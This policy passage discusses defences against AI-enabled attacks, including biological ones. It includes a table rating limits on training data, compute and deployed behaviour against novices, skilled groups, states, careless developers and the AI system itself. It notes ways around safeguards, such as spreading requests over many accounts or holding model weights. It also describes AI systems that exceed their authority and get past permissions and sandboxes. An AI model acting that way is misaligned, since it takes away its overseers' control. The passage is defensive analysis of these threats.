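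Detection is meant to catch attackers who get around any single barrier. Someone might question several AI models, order DNA from different companies and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see only ambiguous activity, but the combination could be alarming, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Anthropic faced a similar problem in connecting thousands of accounts. Pooling the signals requires shared infrastructure that no company or government can build alone, and RAND warns that several of its measures lose their effect if the United States acts by itself.

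The same approach can apply to AI more generally. The table below adds two threats that a strategy against deliberate attacks leaves out: careless developers, and systems that exceed their authority without anyone asking them to. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Threat | Limits on training data | Limits on compute | Limits on deployed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
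| Novice who wants to cause harm | Useful: a beginner can rarely collect the missing data or retrain a model | Weak: a beginner uses a model that somebody else has already trained | Strong on a hosted service with refusals, classifiers and account checks; weak if an altered open model is easy to download |
| Skilled group | Useful while the data is unpublished, because the group can fine-tune a model but may be unable to repeat the experiments | Weak against small tools and fine-tuning; stronger if the group has to train a large model | Moderate on a hosted service, where the group can spread requests over many accounts; nearly absent once it holds the weights |
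| State | Weak: its own laboratories can produce the data | Moderate: large training runs need many chips from few suppliers, but a state may have stockpiles, its own factories or existing models | Weak when the state runs its own copy; some effect if it relies on a foreign service, including for distillation |
| Careless developer | Mixed: access rules can keep dangerous data away from it, but filtering depends on its own care | Useful as a trigger for legal duties on large developers; misses small models and small companies | Mixed: the developer may neglect its own checks, though outside testers and cloud platforms can add others |
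| The system itself | Weak: overstepping takes ordinary skills, although examples of well-behaved AI in the training data may improve its conduct | Indirect: stopping a run can prevent a more capable successor but does not contain the current model | Strongest of the three: training, permissions and sandboxes act directly on conduct, but each has failed in some tests or incidents |
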